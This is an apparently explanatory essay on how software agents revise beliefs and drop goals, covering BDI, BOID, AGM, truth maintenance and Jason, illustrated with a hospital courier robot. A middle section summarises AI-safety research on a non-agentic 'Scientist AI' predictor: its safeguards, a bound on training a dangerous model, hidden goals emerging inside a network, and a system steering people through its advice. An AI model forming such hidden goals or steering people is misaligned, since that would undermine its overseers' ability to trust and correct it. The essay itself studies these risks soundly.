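Newer versions of the design are more explicit about how beliefs affect goals. *The role of goals in belief selection* (Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues, 2009) lists three ways: beliefs activate conditional desires, decide which desires the agent can adopt as goals, and help to select plans.

A conditional desire is a rule for acquiring a desire when some condition holds. In Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2007), *Choosing Your Beliefs*, such a rule has a condition on the agent's beliefs and another on its desires. The courier's rule might be:

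believes(an operation on *W* needs blood), desires(patients get the blood they need) ⇒ desires(blood is on *W*)

The final desire now has its own entry, and the desire for blood on ward 4 is visibly derived from it. But the rule covers only how the agent acquires the derived desire. To remove that desire after giving up the belief, the agent needs reason maintenance, a record of what each state depends on.

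In the 2009 framework, a desire can become a goal only if the agent doesn't already believe it has come true, doesn't believe it is false, and has a plan it believes will achieve the desire. Although desires can conflict, goals have to be consistent with each other, so the agent looks for the largest consistent sets and selects one.

Realism, in this literature, is the requirement that beliefs override desires. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, illustrate it with an example from Richmond Thomason. Someone who believes that it will rain and that rain will make them wet should conclude that they will get wet, even if they would rather stay dry. But someone who believes that a fence is white and wants it to be green can adopt that desire as a goal and paint the fence. The desire is about a later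 time than the belief, so the two don't conflict. A program that ignores times would discard both the desire to stay dry and the desire for a green fence.

Unlike Cohen and Levesque's logic, realism in this sense doesn't make an agent want everything it believes. You can want to go to the dentist and believe that it will hurt without wanting the pain. Broersen and colleagues therefore let the belief component, but not the desire component, pass its inputs through to its outputs.

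### Changing the agent by changing the order

Broersen and colleagues use these ideas in an architecture called BOID, which has separate components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component is a set of rules that turn some propositions into others. The belief component sends its outputs to the other three and receives theirs. When two components conflict, a fixed order determines which one takes priority. Beliefs come first in a realistic agent, which leaves six ways to order the other three.

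The order defines the type of agent. In a stable agent, intentions override desires and obligations, while in an unstable one they give way. A selfish agent puts desires above obligations and a social agent does the reverse. Suppose the courier has already settled on going to its charger, has an obligation to wait while a patient's bed passes, and desires to deliver blood at once:

| Order after beliefs | Type | What the courier does |
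|---|---|---|
| Intentions, obligations, desires | Stable and social | Goes to the charger |
| Obligations, desires, intentions | Unstable and social | Waits |
| Desires, obligations, intentions | Unstable and selfish | Delivers the blood |

The rules are the same in every row. An engineer can also rebuild the inside of one component without changing the others, as long as it still gives the same outputs for the same inputs. BOID therefore has separate storage and a good deal of separability, but not closure, because the desire component's outputs go back into the belief component.

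That feedback helps an agent work out what would follow if a desire came true, but it could lead to wishful thinking. Suppose the robot desires that the blood reach ward 4. It believes that the only lift is broken, and that if the blood reaches ward 4, the lift must be working. If it reasoned from the desire, it could conclude that the lift is working. To prevent this, Broersen and colleagues require an agent with a desire to still apply every belief rule it would apply without that desire. The robot must then go on believing that the lift is broken, but it may keep the desire and leave the rule linking the delivery to the lift unused. A further check, such as whether any plan would work, is needed to stop the robot from pursuing a delivery it believes impossible.

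### Choosing a belief because it is useful

New information sometimes forces an agent to give up one of two beliefs without showing which. Boella and colleagues argue that the agent may then choose between them based on its goals.

Their example is a politician who wants to be re-elected. He believes that a liberal policy lowers unemployment, that higher public spending lowers unemployment, and that lower unemployment leads to re-election. Someone he trusts then convinces him that a liberal policy does not lead to re-election. He has to give up either his belief in the liberal policy or his belief that lower unemployment wins elections:

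| | Only the belief about elections is true | Only the belief about the liberal policy is true |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the belief about elections and raises spending | Re-elected | Not re-elected |
| Keeps the belief about the liberal policy and does nothing | Not re-elected | Not re-elected |

If he wants only re-election, keeping the belief about elections is never worse and may be better. This reasoning assumes that his choice of belief doesn't affect which column is the real one. A well-known argument for disarmament, that disarming is cheaper whether or not there is a nuclear war, fails because disarming might affect whether there is one.

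Now suppose the politician also wants it to be true that liberal policies lower unemployment. Keeping the belief for that reason would be wishful thinking, since believing it doesn't make it true. Boella and colleagues allow an agent's goals to count in favour of a belief because of what the agent could achieve by acting on it, but not because the agent wants the belief to be true.

Their formal rules don't follow this line well. One rule picks the set of beliefs with the best worst case, and in their calculation the politician should keep his belief in the liberal policy under this rule. The rule they label "Wishful Thinking", which picks the set with the best possible outcome, gives the answer they recommend. In the calculation they count trying and failing as worse than not trying, although their definition compares only the desires the agent achieves. If we apply the definition as written,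 the worst cases tie, and a third rule that compares all the outcomes in both rows gives the recommended answer.

Trying may also have a drawback. The 2007 version assigns re-election a value of 100 and avoiding higher spending a value of 10. If the politician thinks the two columns are equally likely, raising spending is still better, because its expected value is 50, compared with 10 for doing nothing. Doing nothing would be better if he gave re-election a probability below 0.1.

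An agent with degrees of belief doesn't need this method. Suppose the courier robot believes that ward 4 is on the second floor and that both lifts go there, and a porter then says that the east lift doesn't go to ward 4. Either the east lift doesn't reach the second floor or the ward isn't on that floor. With the pay-offs used earlier (100 for a needed delivery, −5 for a wasted trip), trying the west lift is worthwhile whenever the probability that it leads to the ward is above 1/21, so the robot can try it without first working out which belief is false.

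Boella and colleagues reply in effect that agents with limited resources save effort by working with one set of beliefs. But the agent may then use the chosen belief for other purposes. If a visitor asks where ward 4 is, the robot answers "the second floor" because that belief suited its delivery. An engineer who gave the robot a different goal might also change what it believes about the building. For tied beliefs, at least, the design gives up both separability and the closure that would keep desires from influencing estimates.

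### Learned parts in the old design

Many recent agents use machine learning for work that earlier programmers did with rules. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys these agents according to which BDI component each learned model replaces. For example, a neural network might turn camera images into beliefs while ordinary code still handles goals. The survey includes agents whose designers never mention BDI, if their parts can be matched to BDI components. A language-model agent that keeps a written description of its surroundings has something like a belief store.

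Ricci and colleagues object to what they call "eliminativism", the tendency to drop concepts such as belief and intention once a learned model performs well without them. They think this weakens the engineering of agents, especially in systems with many of them. Keeping beliefs and intentions as components means they are stored separately, but they remain separable only if the learned part keeps to its role, and training several parts on one shared reward could undermine that. Matching a finished agent to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) scheme is even weaker evidence of separability, since a text file can be called a belief store even if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on it in the way it should depend on beliefs.

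### A language model inside a runtime

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a different division, in which a typical language-model agent has a predictive core, the trained model, and a separate runtime made of ordinary software. The runtime writes a prompt containing the goal, the available tools and earlier observations. The model replies with text that may request an action. The runtime carries out any requested action, adds the result to the prompt and repeats. The paper compares the boundary between model and runtime to Descartes's split between mind and body. In brains, by contrast, prediction developed as part of controlling the body, and no narrow channel of symbols separates prediction from control.

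Dividing an agent into a model and a runtime does not separate its beliefs from its desires. The model contains general knowledge, but it has also learned from text that people wrote in pursuit of their own goals. The runtime holds the record of past observations, which works like a belief store, along with the goal, permissions and stopping rules. If such a system runs the courier and the runtime drops the cancellation message when shortening its record, the model will plan as if the operation were still on. If the runtime is set to stop only after a delivery, it will keep requesting the next step even when the model has responded sensibly to the cancellation.

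An engineer can edit the goal or a remembered message, so the design stores them separately to some extent, but it is less certain that their effects can be separated. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that small changes to the format of prompts or tool descriptions can change an agent's behaviour even when the meaning stays the same, so replacing one entry may have effects unrelated to its content. The model cannot access anything the runtime leaves out of the prompt, but the goal and the evidence arrive together, and nothing prevents the goal from influencing the model's estimates. The model's written reasoning doesn't reliably identify its beliefs either, because it may not reflect the computation that produced the action.

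Further training can also move the boundary between the model and the runtime. When developers use reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools, the model may learn for itself when to stop, how to recover from errors and how to update its memory. The runtime may look the same but control less of what the agent does. According to the paper, development will probably drift in this direction unless developers resist it.

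### Building only the beliefs

Another approach is to build a powerful predictor without desires. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop such a system, called Scientist AI. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes a system that combines a world model, which generates causal theories, with an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reported in November 2026 that the system was still under construction.

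In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They want to increase intelligence while limiting goal-directedness and affordances. Their design has a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which gives probabilities. The generator is allowed to produce misleading arguments because the estimator evaluates them.

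In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) specify two safeguards for the part that estimates, which they call the Predictor. The first is to rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. The cancellation would enter the data as "the surgeons' office sent a message that the operation was cancelled", which is true even if the message was a mistake. The Predictor separately estimates, from all the evidence, whether there is an operation. It should likewise treat people's expressions of goals in the data as something to explain, not as goals to adopt.

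The second safeguard is consequence-invariant training. Developers must not reward, adjust or select a Predictor because of what happens after people use its predictions. This also bars them from choosing between saved versions by how accurate each proved after release. The Predictor can still forecast the consequences of an action, including publishing its own forecast. Separate code, called the scaffold, controls how the forecasts are used, and it withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that giving the answer would raise the risk of harm too much.

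Some forecasts cause the outcomes they predict. Suppose surgeons will prepare for an operation if it is forecast to go ahead, and go home if it is forecast not to. Either forecast would be accurate, so a Predictor that could choose between them would be choosing whether the operation happens. Bengio and colleagues therefore have the Predictor estimate what would follow from each possible forecast. The scaffold then chooses between the forecasts, using criteria that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

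In principle, this design separates beliefs from desires more than the others do. It assumes that beliefs don't entail desires and stores the two separately, so an engineer could change the scaffold's utilities without changing the Predictor's probabilities. The design also comes close to closure in the direction that matters for the courier. The Predictor may represent what people want, as a fact about them, but no one's desires should change its estimate of the probability that ward 4 needs blood.

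The remaining doubt is whether training would really produce such a Predictor. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones at any given level of training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For example, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue, without measuring either value, that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards such errors.

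A hidden goal might still arise inside the network. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would have to show up in the system's explanations or cause a sustained pattern of coordinated errors, but they concede that some internal states may not be expressible in words. The design therefore only partly achieves identifiability. The proof also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

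That last omission matters because people will want such agents. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold that proposes a software patch while the Predictor forecasts the patch's effects. Wiblin (2026), introducing an April 2026 interview with Bengio, reports that Bengio now thinks the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* adds that a system that cannot act can still steer people through its advice.

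A courier built this way could also make the same mistake as the AgentSpeak robot. After the message, the Predictor might correctly estimate a 0.01 probability that ward 4 needs the blood. But if the scaffold queried the Predictor for this probability only once, before the robot set out, the robot would still make the delivery.

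## What happens to a belief that has lost its only support

Even an agent that checks its beliefs before every step will finish a pointless trip if one of those beliefs rests on something it no longer believes. Suppose the courier believes two things:

- the operation is on (*O*)
- if the operation is on, blood is wanted on ward 4 (*O* → *W*)

The robot concludes that blood is wanted on ward 4 (*W*) and plans its trip around that conclusion. The surgeons' message contradicts *O* but not *W*, since someone else on the ward might want the blood. The robot could therefore accept the message and go on believing *W* without contradiction.

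### The AGM theory

The dominant theory of belief revision, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It treats belief as all or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, which contains every sentence that follows from it. A robot that believes *O* therefore also believes "the operation is on or the lift is broken". No real agent could store all this, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as everything the agent is committed to believing.

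Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and whatever then follows. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it. Gärdenfors, in *The dynamics of belief systems* (1992), gives the example of finding out that a measuring instrument is faulty, so that the reasons for some beliefs are no good. Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it. AGM usually defines revision in terms of the other two:

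K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept the cancellation, the courier contracts its beliefs by *O* and then adds ¬*O*.

Contraction has six basic postulates:

| Postulate | What it requires of K ÷ p |
|---|---|
| Closure | It contains everything that follows from it |
| Success | It does not contain p, unless p is a logical truth |
| Inclusion | It contains nothing that was not in K |
| Vacuity | If p was not in K, nothing changes |
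| Extensionality | Contracting by a logically equivalent sentence gives the same result |
| Recovery | Adding p back restores everything in K |

The basic postulates for revision also include closure and extensionality. They require the agent to accept the new sentence, to end up with consistent beliefs unless that sentence contradicts itself, and to add only beliefs that expansion would add. If the new sentence is consistent with K, revision is the same as expansion.

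Recovery is meant to stop agents from giving up more than they have to, but it has odd results. Suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source then reports that Cleopatra had a child, Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

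### How entrenchment settles the courier's case

The postulates leave open what the courier should believe about the blood. Gärdenfors proposed that agents rank their beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, roughly how useful each belief is in inquiry and deliberation, and give up the least entrenched first. A law of nature, for example, is usually more entrenched than a single fact. When an agent gives up p, it keeps another belief q exactly when "p or q" is more entrenched than p.

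By this rule, the courier always keeps *O* → *W*, because "*O*, or if *O* then *W*" is a logical truth, and logical truths are more entrenched than anything else. Whether it keeps *W* depends on how it ranks two other sentences that follow from *O*. One is "*O* or *W*", which is equivalent to "if the operation is off, blood is wanted anyway", and the other is "*O* or not *W*", which is equivalent to "if the operation is off, blood is not wanted".

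| More entrenched | What the courier believes after the message |
|---|---|
| "*O* or *W*" | Blood is wanted on ward 4 |
| "*O* or not *W*" | Blood is not wanted on ward 4 |
| Neither | It has no opinion |

All three results satisfy the AGM postulates. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) retells a similar case from Gärdenfors, in which a man called Oscar is wearing his hat on a rainy day. If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing it, "rain or no hat" is more entrenched than "rain or hat", and an agent that stops believing it is raining also stops believing that Oscar is wearing his hat. So AGM can give the right answer, but only if the entrenchment ranking already reflects which beliefs depend on which. AGM has no rule for how the ranking should change as the agent learns.

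### Revising only the basic beliefs

A belief base contains only the sentences that the agent holds independently of its other beliefs. The agent revises the base and then works out what follows from it, so it loses a derived belief when the base no longer supports that belief.

If the courier robot's base is {*O*, *O* → *W*}, where *O* means that the operation is on and *W* that blood is wanted, the largest part of it that doesn't imply *O* is {*O* → *W*}. Adding ¬*O* gives {*O* → *W*, ¬*O*}, which implies neither *W* nor ¬*W*. The robot has therefore given up *W* without ranking anything. If its rule had been that blood is wanted *if and only if* the operation is on, it would now believe that blood is not wanted. A base also handles the Cleopatra example better. Once the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter have been removed from the base, learning that she had a child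 restores neither belief.

However, the result depends on what the program puts in the base. If a nurse has separately told the robot that blood is wanted, *W* belongs there and should survive the cancellation. But if the program also adds its own conclusions to the base without recording where they came from, *W* survives even when nothing supports it any more.

### A mistaken belief or a changed world

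The surgeons' message might mean that no operation was ever planned on ward 4, or that one was planned and has been cancelled. The robot needs belief revision if it was wrong all along, but if the world has changed, it needs a different process called update, for which Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed separate postulates in 1992. Delgrande and Levesque's *Belief Revision with Sensing and Fallible Actions* lists these alongside the AGM postulates for revision.

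Suppose the robot knows that an operation is planned on either ward 4 or ward 6, but not both. If it learns that the operation was never planned for ward 4, it should conclude that the operation is on ward 6 and take the blood there. If it learns instead that the surgeons have just cancelled anything planned for ward 4, it should conclude nothing about ward 6. The robot updates by working out how the cancellation would affect each situation it thought possible. If the operation was planned for ward 4, there is now no operation, and if it was planned for ward 6, it will still go ahead.

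Update doesn't guarantee that the robot drops *W*. An update that changes each situation as little as possible may remove the operation and leave the blood wanted, unless the robot also knows that cancelling an operation ends the need for blood. Katsuno and Mendelzon suggested attaching times to beliefs, which helps. After a cancellation at 9:05, the robot can still believe that the operation was on at 9:00 and that blood was wanted then. Only the belief that blood is wanted after 9:05 has lost its support.

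An agent may need both to update its beliefs when it acts and to revise them when it senses something unexpected. In Delgrande and Levesque's model, an agent may try to flip the centre switch on a panel but flip the left one by accident. It updates its beliefs as if it had flipped the centre switch. When it later senses that the left switch is on, it revises those beliefs and concludes that it flipped the wrong switch.

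### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Another way to make *W* depend on *O* is to record the dependence when the robot draws the conclusion. In the 1970s, Jon Doyle designed a program at MIT that does this, called a truth maintenance system and later a reason maintenance system. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) describes it as a component of a larger problem-solving program. The system represents each belief by a node and each way of deriving that belief by a justification.

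The system labels a node "in" if it has at least one valid justification and "out" if it has none. The standard kind of justification names some nodes that must be in and others that must be out. If it names none at all, it is always valid, and the node is a premise. If it requires some node to be out, the belief is an assumption, which the agent holds only for lack of evidence against it. The courier's nodes could look like this:

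| Node | Justification | Before the message | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeons booked an operation | Premise | In | In |
| The surgeons cancelled it | None, then a premise | Out | In |
| The operation is on | "Booked" is in and "cancelled" is out | In | Out |
| Blood is wanted on ward 4 | "The operation is on" is in | In | Out |

When the message arrives, the system follows the justifications from node to node and relabels whatever depended on the change.

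Now suppose the robot also believes that the ward's refrigerator is short of this blood type. "Blood is wanted on ward 4" then has two justifications. The cancellation invalidates one, but the other still holds, so the node stays in. If staff later restock the refrigerator, the node goes out.

A node is "out" when it has no valid justification, which doesn't make it false. After the cancellation, the robot has no reason to believe that blood is wanted, but it has a reason to believe the opposite only if the node "blood is *not* wanted" has a valid justification of its own. Programmers who confuse "out" with "false" can write impossible justifications, such as one that makes a node "in" only when that same node is "out".

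The system also has to prevent beliefs from supporting each other in a circle. Suppose the robot infers from *W* that a nurse will be waiting at the ward door, and also has a rule that if a nurse is waiting there, blood is wanted. After the cancellation, each belief still seems validly justified by the other. To avoid this, Doyle's system keeps a node *in* only if it can trace a non-circular argument for it.

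The system doesn't represent what its nodes mean, so the larger program has to mark "the operation is on" and "the operation is off" as contradictory. If both become beliefs, the system traces their support back to the underlying assumptions and defeats one of them. It never removes a premise this way, so if the programmer had entered "the operation is on" and the cancellation as premises, the contradiction would remain.

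### The dispute over keeping reasons

Doyle's system is the usual example of the foundations theory of belief revision. In this theory, an agent may hold a derived belief only while it has a non-circular argument for that belief from basic beliefs. In the rival coherence theory, an agent keeps a belief as long as it fits with the agent's other beliefs, regardless of where it came from, and changes its beliefs as little as possible. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and Gärdenfors argued for the coherence theory.

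They appealed partly to psychological evidence, reported by Doyle, that people rarely remember the reasons for their beliefs and often keep a belief after its original evidence has been completely destroyed. Harman took this to show that people don't keep track of what supports their beliefs. He thought it absurd to call most of their beliefs irrational for that reason, and concluded that it can be rational to keep a belief after it has lost its original support. Under his principle of conservatism, an agent is justified in continuing to believe something unless it has a special reason not to.

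*Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) defends the more intuitive view that it is irrational to keep a belief after learning that its evidence was bad, and does so without relying on the foundations theory. It treats such cases as "positive undermining", which the coherence theory already recognises as grounds for giving up a belief. Someone who has merely forgotten the evidence has no particular reason for doubt, but someone who learns that it was worthless does. The courier is in the second position, so even a coherence theorist can say that it should drop *W*. But to do that, the robot has to know that *W* rested on the operation, and for a machine this usually means having a record of it. (Doyle adds that a useful machine needn't reason as people do.)

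Gärdenfors also objected that keeping track of the sources of beliefs takes an extreme amount of work and is rarely worthwhile, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. A hospital courier may have to withdraw one whenever a surgeon changes the schedule. Doyle points out that Gärdenfors gave no figures for how much work either approach takes. If no justification requires a node to be out, updating takes at most time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved. With assumptions, the time can grow exponentially. But it can also grow exponentially with a fixed entrenchment ranking, and an agent that draws new conclusions also has to keep the ranking up to date.

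Gärdenfors hoped that entrenchment would make separate records of reasons unnecessary. One proposed definition counts a belief as a reason for another if giving up the first always means giving up the second. This works when a belief has only one reason, but it fails for the courier, which has two reasons for *W*. If the courier gives up its belief in either the operation or the shortage, the other still supports *W*, so the definition counts neither as a reason. Doyle doubts that any definition based only on the entrenchment of the reason, the belief it supports, and their logical combinations would solve this.

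Doyle also argues that the two theories are closer than they look. An engineer can build Harman's conservatism into a truth maintenance system by giving a belief an extra justification that holds as long as nobody has directly challenged the belief. If *W* had such a justification, the courier would still believe it after the cancellation. An agent also doesn't have to use every reason it records, and Doyle and Wellman designed a system that consults its records only when that seems worthwhile.

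*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. An engineer still has to decide what to store, and a robot with neither records nor a suitable ranking won't drop *W* just because some equivalent system would. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) argues that AGM was never a good model of coherence, since a logically closed belief set doesn't distinguish derived beliefs from non-derived ones.

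### Belief revision in AgentSpeak and Jason

Early versions of Jason, the interpreter for AgentSpeak programs, didn't check whether new beliefs were consistent with old ones. Alechina, Bordini and colleagues, in *Automating Belief Revision for AgentSpeak*, added a procedure that does. Suppose the courier has this plan:

```
+operation(Ward) : true
   <- +wanted(blood, Ward).
```

When the robot runs the plan, it adds `wanted(blood, ward4)` to its beliefs and records that `operation(ward4)` supports it. To give up `operation(ward4)`, it then does the following:

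1. It deletes every justification that relies on `operation(ward4)`.
2. It looks at the justifications *for* `operation(ward4)`. If one rests on no other belief, the robot deletes it. Otherwise, it gives up the least preferred belief that the justification rests on, using the same procedure.
3. It deletes `operation(ward4)`.

In the coherence style, the procedure ends there, and the robot still believes that blood is wanted on ward 4, although nothing supports that belief any more. In the reason-maintenance style, the procedure also deletes any belief left without a justification. The programmer chooses the style. Alechina and colleagues give the example of an agent that believes a company's shares are worth buying because the company is well managed. If the agent learns that the company is not well managed, only the reason-maintenance style makes it give up its belief about the shares.

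The contraction takes time of order *kr* + *n*, where *n* is the number of beliefs, *r* the number of plans and *k* the largest number of beliefs that support any one conclusion. Ranking the beliefs by preference adds *n* log *n* + *kr*. Revising a belief base in full classical logic is much harder (NP-complete or worse), because the agent must check whether complicated sentences are consistent. Alechina and colleagues avoid this by allowing only simple facts and their negations as beliefs, and one rule of inference. Their contraction satisfies all the basic AGM postulates except Recovery.

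Their revision satisfies all of them except the one that requires the agent to accept new information. By default, Jason ranks what the agent has perceived above what others have told it, and newer information above older information from a similar source. If the courier has looked through the theatre window and recorded the operation as something it perceived, it will reject the surgeons' message. *Belief Revision in the GOAL Agent Programming Language* (Spurkeland, Jensen and Villadsen, 2013) describes a more dangerous case. A driverless car sees that the other road has a red light and infers that the car there will stop, but that car sends a message that its brakes have failed. If the first car ranks its own perceptions above messages, it discards the warning and crashes.

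Sometimes the rule is wrong, not the facts. If the robot sees that ward 4 doesn't want blood, the procedure may make it give up its belief in the operation, even though the mistake was the rule that every operation needs blood. Jensen and Villadsen's *Plan-belief Revision in Jason* therefore treats plans, such as this rule, as beliefs that the agent can also give up. This doesn't increase the order of the running time. The paper ranks perceptions above built-in plans, and built-in plans above messages. A robot that had seen the operation would therefore give up the plan, while one that had only been told about it would give up its belief in the operation.

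A discarded belief can also come back. If the robot gives up *W* before its rule about the refrigerator has run, it will derive *W* again when the rule runs. Spurkeland and colleagues therefore want every applicable rule to run before the agent gives anything up, but Jason doesn't do this.

Dropping *W* doesn't necessarily stop the trip either, because Alechina and colleagues still rely on the programmer to write a plan that drops the delivery.

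## Whether a motive should lapse with its only reason

Suppose the surgeons' message has arrived, and the courier robot no longer believes that anyone on ward 4 needs blood. David Hume thought that in people the motive would then disappear too. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he gives the example of wanting a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent: "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". Likewise, he thought, someone who wills an action only as a means to some good becomes indifferent to it once they discover that it doesn't produce that good.

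Hume presents this as a fact about people, and his theory leaves little room for turning it into a rule. He held that a passion is unreasonable only when a false judgement accompanies it, and that even then the fault lies in the judgement. A courier that corrects its beliefs and keeps heading for ward 4 no longer makes any false judgement, so Hume would have no grounds for calling it unreasonable. To conclude that the robot *should* stop, we need an argument:

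1. The robot's desire to make the trip is a derived desire. It has no force beyond what it gets from a final desire (that patients get the blood they need) and the belief that the trip serves it.
2. The robot has given up that belief.
3. Nothing else in its beliefs and final desires favours the trip.
4. An agent should not go on pursuing something that nothing in its beliefs and final desires favours.

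Therefore, the robot should stop pursuing the trip.

### Whether a derived desire has any force of its own

Michael Smith thinks a derived desire is "nothing over and above" a final desire and a belief about means, suitably related. His argument, discussed by Cox (2020) in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, is that derived desires disappear as soon as the agent loses either the belief or the final desire. Smith sees no reason why they would if the belief and the final desire had merely caused them at some earlier time.

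But Cox points out that a cause can also sustain its effect, as when a light stays on only while its switch is on. The belief and the final desire might produce and sustain a third state, or there might be no third state. Cox regards this as an empirical question and thinks that, for people, the evidence favours Smith's view that there is none. A mind without the third state needs fewer parts, and the third state would add nothing, since a rational agent with the belief and the final desire is already disposed to act. If the third state existed, its link to its causes would sometimes break, leaving "stray" desires that Cox says nobody has observed.

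Cox rejects a quicker argument for the same view. The argument goes that anyone who wants to stay healthy, believes that exercise is a means to health and is fully rational must want to exercise, so perhaps wanting to exercise just consists in meeting those conditions. But if "fully rational" means conforming to the principles of rationality, wanting to exercise is part of what makes the person fully rational, so it can't also consist in being fully rational. In the same way, paying your taxes is part of what makes you law-abiding. If "fully rational" means only being disposed to conform, the link is at most a law of nature, and the argument requires a stricter necessity.

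We can tell whether a robot has a separate desire for a trip by reading its program. A courier that recalculates the trip's value at every step has no such desire. The AgentSpeak courier has one because it stores the trip as a goal, so its programmer should expect some desires to outlast the reasons for them.

Smith's account also barely covers intentions. Smith and Harcourt (2004), in *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*, describe instrumental rationality as coherence between an agent's final desires and its beliefs about means, and deny that it is a condition on choices or intentions. A robot could be coherent in this sense and still have an old intention to go to ward 4. The rule against pursuing something without any reason to do so therefore has to apply directly to the intention.

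The lapse argument doesn't depend on Hume's view that every action needs a desire behind it. Thomas Nagel distinguished motivated desires, which an agent reaches by deliberating, from unmotivated ones such as hunger. He argued in 1970 that a motivated desire need not come from an unmotivated one. If I act because I believe the act will make me happy later, it follows that I want to be happy later, but this want may be just another way of saying that the belief moved me. Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, replies that this can't show that no separate desire is needed as a cause. (After all, calling a mark a footprint implies that a foot made it, and the foot was still a real cause.)

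If Nagel is right that a belief can move an agent without a separate desire, giving up the belief removes everything that moved the robot. But on the Humean view, the robot still has its final desire that patients get the blood they need after it turns back, and that desire can send it to ward 6. Pigden attributes a more extreme view to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, on which desires never help cause action. If that were true of the robot, it would have no separate desire that an engineer could preserve.

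T. M. Scanlon's idea of a judgement-sensitive attitude comes closer to a rule. A fully rational agent acquires such an attitude when it judges that there is enough reason to have it, and loses it when it judges that there isn't. Intentions are like this, but hunger isn't, since nobody is irrational for staying hungry after deciding not to eat. The courier's low-battery signal resembles hunger, but the courier's plan to visit ward 4 is an intention, so it should depend on what the courier believes about ward 4.

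### Motives that outgrow their origins

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that motives often outlast their original reasons, and that something first wanted as a means can become an end in itself. He describes a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living but still longs for the sea now that he is a wealthy banker. Similarly, a good workman can't do a slipshod job even when his high standards cost him money.

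Allport also cites experiments. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when full. Rats trained on a long route kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one. Another researcher put an irritant on rats' ears. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still making many cleaning movements, although a microscope showed no irritation. Workers who had sped up for special incentives kept up the pace after the incentives ended.

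Much of this evidence concerns habits, and a rat may have a habit of doing something without desiring to do it. The sailor is a better example of a desire, but Allport gives no data on sailors. Still, such examples challenge Cox's claim that nobody has observed stray desires. Cox could say that the banker's longing is no longer derived, since the need to earn a living no longer explains it. But if we count every derived desire that outlives its reason as a new final desire, the claim that there are no stray desires becomes true by definition and can't support Smith's account.

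William McDougall, another psychologist, objected that habits don't gain driving force as people perfect them. People don't usually walk just because they have learned how. Allport agreed and limited the claim to what is still incomplete, such as a skill someone is learning or an interest in science that nobody can exhaust.

If long practice had given the courier a final desire to visit ward 4, that desire would favour the trip even without the operation, so the lapse argument wouldn't apply. The robot would satisfy motivational consistency while carrying blood to an empty theatre. Its engineer would still have reason to complain about the robot's final desires, but not about how it responds to news. A motive also doesn't become worth having just because it has become independent. Allport, for example, used the same principle to explain phobias that continue after patients discover how they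 began.

### When the belief weakens but does not go

The lapse argument assumes that the belief is simply gone, but a robot with degrees of belief may only become less confident. Let *p* be its probability that the operation needs the blood. With the utilities used earlier, carrying on is worth 100*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 105*p* − 5, turning back is worth 0, and calling the ward before deciding is worth 100*p* − 2. The best choice is then:

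| Probability that the operation needs the blood | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Turn back |
| Between 0.02 and 0.6 | Call the ward |
| Above 0.6 | Carry on |

After the cancellation message, the courier's probability is 0.01. The motive is then outweighed but still exists, and it would disappear only if the probability were zero.

A robot that stores beliefs without probabilities may suspend a belief without reversing it. Suppose it receives a message that the surgeons are reviewing the day's list. The robot stops believing that there is an operation, but doesn't come to believe that there isn't one. It still believes there *may* be one, which is a reason to find out more. The lapse argument therefore doesn't yet apply, because this remaining belief supports continuing, or at least waiting.

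Philosophers disagree about what happens to an intention while someone is reconsidering it. John Broome thinks that once people begin to reconsider an intention, they may drop it permanently. Del Corral (2015), in *Diachronic Requirements on Practical Commitments*, thinks the intention is only suspended. On this view, if you planned to tidy your desk, wondered whether to answer your emails instead, and were interrupted before deciding, you would still have the plan.

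The courier needs a rule for what to do when it calls the ward and nobody answers. If it learns nothing from the silence, it should carry on at a probability of 0.3 and turn back at 0.03, even though calling was the best choice in both cases. So neither resuming the old plan nor dropping it works as a default.

### Having set out, promised or made arrangements

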